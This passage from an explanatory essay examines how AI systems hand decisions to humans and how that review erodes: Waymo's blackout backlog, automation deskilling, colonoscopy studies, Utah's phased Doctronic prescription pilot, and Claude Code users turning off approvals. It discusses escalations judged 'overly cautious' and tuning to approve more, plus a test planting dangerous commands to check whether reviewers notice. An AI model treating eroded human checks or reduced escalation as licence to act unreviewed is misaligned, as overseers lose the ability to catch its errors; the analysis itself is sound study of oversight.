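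Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. If so, the cars followed their deferral rule correctly, and the service failed because too few people were free to answer.

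### How a backlog builds up

A simple example shows how quickly this can happen, though it doesn't reconstruct what actually happened. The times are invented, the 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and Waymo's figure of 70 agents dates from two months later and covers every city it serves.

Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 829 cars that each send one request an hour send about 14 a minute in total, enough to keep seven agents busy. If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, the total rises to about 166 a minute, and the backlog grows by 26 requests a minute.

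The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. With 829 cars and 140 answers a minute, each car gets an answer every 5.9 minutes on average. If it drives for five of those minutes, it stands still for about 55 seconds. This delay is tolerable, but it gets much worse if the cars ask more often or the agents take longer to answer.

| Driving time between requests | Agent's time per answer | Average stop | Cars standing still at any moment |
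| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.9 minutes | 129 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6.8 minutes | 479 |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 549 |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 9.8 minutes | 689 |

In a real blackout, cars would probably ask for help more often, because they meet dark signals at one junction after another, and agents would probably take longer to answer, because a junction full of confused drivers is harder to judge. If each car asked every two minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would need about 166 agents to answer every car immediately, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

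The average deferral rate is a poor guide to how many people a service needs. Requests on an ordinary day have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and a burst pipe in another, so they spread out over time, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem within an hour. Suppose the prescription service gets 1,000 requests a day and hands 2% of them to a doctor. If a manufacturer recalls a tablet that 15% of the patients take, the doctor gets 150 requests that day instead of about 20.

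An event can also be rare for each car but predictable for the company. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power.

A shared failure can also start inside the service. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). A hundred human taxi drivers are very unlikely to stop working at the same time, so a city that replaces them with one company's software needs more emergency help in reserve, even if the software causes fewer problems in total.

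The order in which agents answer requests matters too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent wastes time by answering a car that can't move until the one in front does. Smith suspects that companies in this industry often manage their request queues badly, which would make delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since created a kind of triage system, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It declined at the same hearing to give its ratio of remote operators to cars in service or to say when it would add capacity.

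### Designing a question away

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the need for agents. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer confirmation requests.

The second change is designed to remove most deferrals of one kind. It gives the cars one more fact about their surroundings, so it didn't require a better driving model. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when its small fleet could send only a few at a time.

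The cost rule helps explain why the old precaution stopped making sense. In the prescription example, the cost of asking, c, was the price of the doctor's time. For a car at a junction, c also includes the delay to its passengers and to everyone behind it, which grows with the queue. Asking may be worthwhile when the answer takes ten seconds, but not when it takes seven minutes and an ambulance is waiting. A good deferral rule would therefore make cars ask less readily as the queue got longer, but a fixed confidence threshold does not change with the queue.

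Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often agents told cars to wait. Waymo has given up very little if agents approved nearly every crossing, but if they often spotted a pedestrian or a speeding car that the software had missed, it has given up a useful check to keep traffic moving. Waymo's filing doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

People who expect the human role to disappear can cite this as a model of how engineers find a recurring reason that cars request help and remove it. But the blackout setting helps only with blackouts. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars would again request help at once, this time with cracked roads and fallen wires. The requests that remain after each fix are also rarer, so the people on standby get less practice at answering them.

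### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people lose the ability to take over. It is mainly about industrial plants, where operators supervise automatic controls. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. After long periods without practice, the operators then have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day.

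Manual skill fades when people don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. After enough time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the process or with their own last adjustment.

Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Someone taking over also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Waymo's agents can't do this, because they get involved only when a car sends them a question.

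Deferral solves one of the problems Bainbridge described. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching for something that almost never happens, so an automatic alarm has to do it. A system that defers provides that alarm, as long as it detects the problem. But the person it defers to still needs skill, knowledge and an understanding of the situation.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

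### What the colonoscopy studies found

Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect deskilling but doesn't estimate how large it would be. Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas. These are growths that can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

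Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

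Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, higher than their unaided rate at the time but lower than their earlier unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if using it had made their doctors worse at the unassisted examinations in the comparison group.

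The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra workload could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

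The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by luck alone when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these adenomas matter more for cancer.

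*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

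| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This range is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69.

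The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. A deferral system is closer to the Polish situation, since it passes some cases to experts while it continues to handle the rest. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a hospital that has to work without its software for months.

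Sánchez classes the Polish result as a signal from a single study, not an established effect, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent. Both descriptions are fair, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured the effect of deferring to AI, because the doctors still did every examination themselves and the software only marked the screen. A doctor whose software handles 98% of prescription requests loses nearly all of that practice. The effect on skill could therefore be much larger, and the Norwegian result can't rule that out.

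### How new experts learn

Experienced staff can rely for a while on skills they already have, but new staff still have to learn them. Junior doctors usually learn on routine cases, which are plentiful and fairly safe and show them what normal looks like, but machines take over these cases first.

Suppose the prescription service gets 10,000 requests a year, and a new doctor has to decide 500 under supervision to become competent. If people handle every request, that is enough to train 20 doctors a year. If the software handles all but the 200 hardest, training one doctor takes two and a half years, and that doctor has to learn on the most difficult cases without having seen many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, the experienced doctors get less practice because the trainee is taking their cases.

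The clinic can give trainees old requests to work on, but it has little incentive to pay for this because a doctor it has trained can leave for a competitor. A clinic that hires doctors trained elsewhere saves money as long as other clinics keep training them. If all the clinics automate at the same time, the shortage may appear only when the older doctors retire, and training replacements would take years.

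AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study followed only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced group did no worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is less reassuring than it seems, because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The group also had about 17 months more experience by then, so some improvement would be expected, although the researchers found no significant effect of time itself.

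Software that points out a polyp to a trainee gives feedback on a case the trainee is doing. If the software does the case alone, the trainee gets no practice or feedback. A company that wants to keep experts available could therefore use its AI to teach people on cases they still decide themselves, but it would have to leave them enough cases to practice on.

### What readiness costs

Bainbridge suggested simulators for people who no longer do the job every day. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training people to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for the unexpected has to teach general strategies. Simulation is cheap when the work consists of reading and deciding. A prescription service can replay old requests whose outcomes it knows, and Waymo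 could replay recorded street scenes to its agents, but handling a colonoscope is harder to practise this way.

Bainbridge also suggests having people do the real task by hand for a short period in every shift. Suppose the prescription service's software gets 0.5% of routine requests wrong, doctors get 3% wrong, and only 200 hard requests in 10,000 go to a doctor. If the clinic also gives its doctors 500 routine requests, their time costs $10,000 at $20 a request, and they make about 12 more mistakes than the software would have made. The clinic can avoid these extra mistakes by using the software's answers and showing them to the doctors only after the doctors have decided for themselves.

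At $1,000 per mistake, this practice pays for itself if it prevents more than ten mistakes on the 200 hard requests. That means the doctors' error rate on those requests would have to rise from 3% to more than 8% without it. A clinic could measure this by giving only some doctors the practice and comparing the two groups' answers on hard requests.

The practice costs the same however few cases the software hands over, so the cost per handover rises as deferral declines. With 200 handovers, practice adds $50 to the $20 that each one already costs, and the doctors must be 7 percentage points more accurate than the software to be worth asking. With 20 handovers, it adds $500, and the required advantage rises to 52 points. A clinic that counted these costs would probably stop deferring altogether, even if its doctors were still much better on the remaining cases. The human share could therefore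 fall slowly for years and then drop suddenly to zero. Where a mistake costs $100,000, however, the required advantage is only about half a percentage point even with 20 handovers, so keeping the doctors in practice is still worthwhile.

Rotating experts between ordinary work and support for the AI system spreads the cost of keeping them ready. A doctor might see patients in person four days a week and spend the fifth handling cases the software refers. This keeps the doctor's skills fresh and gives the service a reserve to call in when requests surge. Waymo also has a reserve, with more than 100 specialists on call for its most serious incidents. But rotation works only while experts still have ordinary work to do. If the doctor's clinic automates too, that practice disappears. Experts who are busy elsewhere also can't always come at once.

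None of these remedies guarantees that a person will answer, so a system also needs a safe fallback. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. A prescription service could send a week's supply of the usual tablets while the patient waits for a doctor, but that would be wrong if the tablets are causing the problem. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that they often design their cars to reach a safer state, typically by pulling off the road, if the cars can't contact an agent in time.

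Some Waymo cars in San Francisco waited at junctions. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person has to be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car can bring itself to safety.

A fallback that is safe for one car may also be unsafe when hundreds of cars use it together. Hundreds of robotaxis looking for a place to park at the kerb, for example, can block a district. San Francisco received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The city has asked California's regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to test them in joint exercises with local agencies on request.

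## How human review is withdrawn in stages

Organisations usually reduce human review gradually. Sometimes a regulator sets the stages in advance and decides when the software may move to the next one, as Utah is trying with repeat prescriptions. In other cases nobody plans the change, and users check less as they come to trust the software. Users of coding agents have already cut back their checking considerably in this way.

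### The Doctronic pilot

The company Doctronic offers free health advice from a chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. In January 2026, its software began handling repeat prescriptions in Utah under an agreement that the state will not enforce certain licensing rules. Patients pay $4 per refill, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

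The patient first proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If everything fits, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

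The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections, and the software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, states that the list also leaves out short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a blood test for people who take chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

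The May 2026 memo proposes several restrictions. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would be removed from the list. Before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other risks, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. These fixed rules would apply regardless of the software's confidence level.

The agreement, signed in October 2025 and published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), sets out three phases.

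| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The move from phase one to phase two crosses the delegation boundary, because the patient can then get the tablets before any doctor has seen the request. A pharmacist still fills the prescription in every phase, knows that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a doctor.

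Accounts of phase two differ. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in that phase. The report may be mistaken, or the state may have amended the plan, which it can do in writing. Checking only 10% would leave the state much less certain about how often serious mistakes happen. If doctors reviewed 1,250 patients and found no serious mistakes, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.24%, with 95% confidence. If they reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 patients in phase two, the bound would be 0.86%.

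The agreement specifies what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score that the software must reach. It also sets no error rate that would return the pilot to an earlier phase, although the state can end the pilot at any time. The agreement therefore fixes how many patients doctors check in each phase but leaves officials to judge whether the results are good enough.

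As of August 2026, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state had continued full review for longer than the plan required. In July, the company said it expected to move to fully automated refills soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agreement runs for 12 months from October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Without an extension, the company would have had less than three months left for the other two phases.

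Doctronic has a financial reason to hurry, since a $4 fee probably doesn't cover a doctor's review of each request.

### The first five months of results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The table shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 250 requests.

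| | Share | Out of 250 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 180 |
| – First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| – First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 6% | 11 |
| – Neither doctor approved | 3% | 5 |
| Software escalated to a doctor | 28% of requests | 70 |
| – Doctor agreed with the escalation | 69% of those | 48 |
| – Doctor called it overly cautious | 31% | 22 |

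With a sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the 91% and about 11 for the 31%.

The state reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The first doctor approved 91%, and a second doctor looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If second doctors had read every case and been just as strict, they would also have questioned 9% of the renewals, including the 3% that neither doctor approved. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85%.

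Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap to normal disagreement between reviewers, which explains part of it. But second doctors upheld about a third of the first doctors' objections, compared with the 9% or so expected if the objections had been random, so some of these renewals probably did need more information.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and the company benefits from high agreement. The doctors may have been fair, but outsiders can't tell. The state has since started an independent review. The American College of Physicians told the licensing board in a letter that it wants independently validated evidence before any move to autonomous renewals (American College of Physicians).

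An independent doctor who read the same material as the software would still miss some errors. TechTarget reports that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Suppose a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient collected but not their test results, so the software and the doctor would both approve the renewal, and the pilot would count this mistake as an agreement. Most of a human reviewer's value may lie in finding out what the software didn't ask. The doctors who withheld approval did so because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

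The state considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their record or have a free video visit, and ask those who refuse why. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, whom the service could help most. By one estimate, they make up about 22% of Utah adults.

Some evidence about severity is reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk of each disagreement between its software and its doctors, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate".

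But even if phase one ends with no serious mistakes among its 250 patients, the rule of three excludes only serious error rates above 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a seriously wrong decision. The upper bound for wrongful renewals is higher, because only the requests that the software recommended for renewal count towards it. If those came from 180 of the 250 patients, the bound is about 1.7%.

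The 250 patients are also spread across some 190 drugs, so many drugs will have come up once or not at all. MedBound Times reports that doctors will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stronger test, but the signed agreement sets the requirement at 250 patients. The state proposed removing flecainide after doctors and pharmacists objected. That proposal probably could not have come from the pilot's data, because a sample this small would include few people who take the drug.

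Results from the actual task matter because they can differ from results on other tasks. *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the state had earlier said the software's recommendations matched doctors' more than 99% of the time. That figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. On prescription renewals in Utah, the first doctor agreed with the software 91% of the time.

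### When an escalation is "overly cautious"

The 31% of escalations that doctors called overly cautious made up nearly 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more such requests. If it could eliminate only those escalations, the system would escalate about 19% of requests instead of 28%, with no loss of safety.

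In practice, a looser threshold will also let through some requests that needed a doctor. If a doctor's review costs $20 and a mistake costs $1,000, as in the earlier example, the change is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 50 of the released requests leads to a mistake that a doctor would have prevented. Suppose the new threshold released the 22 unnecessary escalations in the table and one of the 48 necessary ones. If that one went wrong, the company would save $460 on reviews and cause $1,000 of harm.

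The state is in less of a hurry than the company. Its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, says that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that officials aren't rushing to reduce it.

Before the company changes the threshold, outside doctors should judge the escalated requests with access to the patients' records but without knowing what the software decided. Fierce Healthcare mentions a second reader only for disputed renewals. If one doctor can call an escalation unnecessary, but an objection to a renewal gets a second opinion, both rules favour sending fewer cases to doctors.

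The company should then test the new setting on fresh requests while doctors still decide them, and record which ones the setting would have released. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 50 of those releases is a mistake, the company would need 150 of them with no mistakes. If the new setting releases about 9% of requests, that takes roughly 1,700 requests, several times as many as phase one may provide. A change made after 250 patients would therefore rest mostly on the company's judgment.

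Some overcaution may also be worth keeping because it protects against mistakes in unfamiliar cases. An escalation can look unnecessary once a doctor has read the request and found nothing wrong, even if it was a reasonable precaution. The average burden of the escalations matters more than how many turned out to be harmless.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. On medical grounds, they argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

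Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told reporters that the state had in effect said "no, you don't have a say in it". Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the programme, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. Officials also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data and later set up a working group with it.

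The reply addresses the risk to patients in phase one, but the board's argument is mainly about later phases. If each refill needs a doctor's judgment, good results while a doctor reviews every case don't justify removing the doctor.

The state's better answer is in its May memo, which compares the software with what actually happens to refill requests. Clinics often process them in a queue, where a covering clinician approves each one with little review. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Many patients who can't get a refill stop taking their tablets. The memo cites an estimate that links around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicines as prescribed.

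The board compares the software with careful doctors, while the state compares it with busy ones. The state's comparison is more relevant to whether patients will be better off, but the state concedes that it isn't entirely fair either. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Changes over time also matter most in long-term illness, and neither a dispensing record nor one chat with an AI reliably captures them.

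The pilot can't settle this disagreement as designed, because it has no comparison group. The state could have the same independent doctors judge a few hundred ordinary refills from Utah clinics alongside Doctronic's, without knowing which were which. If the clinics' refills turned out worse, the board's objection would be much weaker. The state would also have to find out whether the service reaches people who would otherwise go without their medicine. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

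### Other pilots and the idea of a licence

Utah has waived licensing rules for other AI services too. Axios mentions some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme that some schools are testing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) names ElizaChat and Dentacor as the state's earlier partners.

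Doctronic's three phases would transfer better to some of these services than to others. A prescription renewal, like most dental diagnoses, is a single decision that can wait for a doctor. A therapy session is a conversation, which would be too slow if a therapist had to approve each reply. An AI therapy service therefore more or less has to start with someone watching the session or reviewing it afterwards, so it skips the phase in which a mistake can't yet reach anyone. It is also harder to judge whether a reply to a troubled teenager was correct, which makes an agreement rate less informative.

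Each of these arrangements is a separate deal between the state and a company. In November 2025, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed that AI systems doing clinicians' work should need a licence, as clinicians do. In a *Health Affairs* article quoted by TechTarget, Bressman argues that medicine will need common standards for when such systems are ready to practise. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in May 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how long doctors should stay on each case, so licensing appeals to people on both sides.

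One appealing option is to license AI systems the way doctors are licensed. New doctors pass exams, work under supervision, and then practise without anyone approving each decision. A board can suspend them if they do badly. Phase one of the Utah pilot resembles the supervised period. A licence would add a single pass mark for every company, which the Doctronic agreement lacks.

But a doctor's licence relies on things that aren't true of software. Examiners can trust a short exam because they know what people who pass can usually do. A doctor also changes little in the year after passing, while a company can change its software overnight. In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where a company makes large changes to a system after its approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first. And an incompetent doctor harms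 their own patients, whereas a fault in licensed software could simultaneously affect every patient who uses it.

A workable licence would therefore have to cover a specific version of the software for a specific task and require new tests after important changes. It would be much narrower than a medical licence and closer to Liu and Liu's approach of setting autonomy task by task.

The system is likely to handle more kinds of prescriptions over time. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injected drugs once the system has proved safe. He also expects AI to prescribe for conditions such as strep throat and recurrent urinary infections before long (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)). A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that either step is safe. When software renews a prescription, a doctor has already made the diagnosis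 and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm, but a first prescription for a sore throat has none of these protections.

### How users of coding agents stop checking

No one set phases for withdrawing human review of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, and each user could decide when to relax that requirement. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how users did so.

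People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. For people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The longest one in a thousand of the agent's turns also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes or asks something, or the user interrupts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

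Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercised oversight, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions. The Decoder puts more weight on how little the interruptions increased. Users who have stopped approving actions need to interrupt more just to keep the same control. Both readings fit the data, which can't show whether users interrupted when it mattered.

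These comparisons use different people with different amounts of experience, so they don't prove that experience caused the change. People who distrusted the agent may have left long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. As tasks got harder, human involvement therefore depended more on the agent's decision to ask.

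The reasons for these stops suggest which handovers will last. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of them, to ask about a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. Most stops were therefore about what the user wanted or controlled, and few of these would go away just because the model got better at programming. A better model might still ask less, because it could guess the user's wishes more accurately. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments, and that another Claude model classified the stops.

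Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more recent figures, from about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users with more expertise in the task delegated more. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. An expert may know better what to ask for and what to check at the end, so heavy delegation isn't necessarily careless.

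In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic was also announcing that an automated check would replace most requests for approval, so it had a reason to show that people were bad at approving actions.

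Most of the actions were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless. To find out whether people were paying attention, a research firm hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

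### Trust is not a measure of reliability

Anthropic argues that users give its agent less freedom than it can handle. The agent's longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when the company released better models, which suggests that something other than ability was limiting its autonomy. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

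Scoring half on a difficult test is impressive, but it doesn't justify ending human review. If users' trust followed the models' reliability, it should have jumped when reliability did. Its smooth increase fits equally well with users relaxing because nothing bad had happened to them recently, whichever model they were using.

Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions has learned a lot about its common errors, and can reasonably stop reading every command that lists the files in a folder. But if none of those sessions ended in disaster, the rule of three excludes only a disaster rate above one in 250, so the user could still expect up to three disasters in the next 750 sessions. Mistakes that nobody notices also don't reduce trust, and a user who has stopped checking will notice fewer of them.

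Trust may be a good enough guide to when checks can be relaxed in much coding work. The person who relaxes them usually bears the consequences, tests can reveal many faults before anyone uses the program, and only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible. But Anthropic notes that checking an AI's work in medicine or law may take as much expertise as doing it. A patient who gets the wrong tablets also had no part in deciding how closely to check the software, which is a strong reason for a regulator to set the stages in medicine, even if this delays a useful service.

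A regulator's stages don't prevent reviewers from becoming less careful, however. A Doctronic doctor who has approved a hundred sensible renewals in a row is in much the same position as a programmer who has approved a hundred harmless commands. On paper, phase one is full review throughout, but the doctors may be checking less closely by the end, and the agreement rate would then rise without any improvement in the software.

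This also affects the 1.2% bound, which assumes that the doctors notice every serious mistake. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 patients rules out only rates above 2.4%. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that even very experienced doctors might notice fewer than half.

Utah could measure this directly by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the doctors' queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a pharmacy. It could also have doctors decide some requests before they see the software's answer. Either would add little work while doctors still read every case, but from phase two onwards, a planted error that a doctor missed would be much harder to separate from the real ones.

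## Who answers for a decision made without a person

Suppose the Utah pilot reaches its third phase, and the software renews naproxen, a painkiller on its list, for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail. No doctor sees the request, and she ends up in hospital. A hurried doctor could have made the same mistake, but then the woman would have known whom to complain about.

A patient harmed by a medical decision may want someone to explain it, and she may ask whether anyone had something to lose if it went wrong. She may also need money for treatment and want an authority to punish whoever was at fault or stop it happening again. A doctor who makes the decision is accountable in all four ways, even if an insurer pays, but when software decides, different parties can provide these forms of accountability.

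| Function | What it takes | Where it needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the decision | A record of what the software knew and did, and someone who can interpret it | In the organisation, unless the patient needs reasons before the decision |
| Having something at stake | A decision-maker who loses something if the patient does badly | Disputed |
| Compensating harm | A rule about who owes the money, and enough money | Nowhere, once the rule and the money exist |
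| Being open to sanction | An authority that can take away something the wrongdoer values | In the organisation |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem of responsibility for AI into four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The division is useful because closing one gap may leave another open. For example, an insurer could pay a patient in full without anyone finding out why the software missed her kidney disease.

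### The argument that a doctor must own the risk

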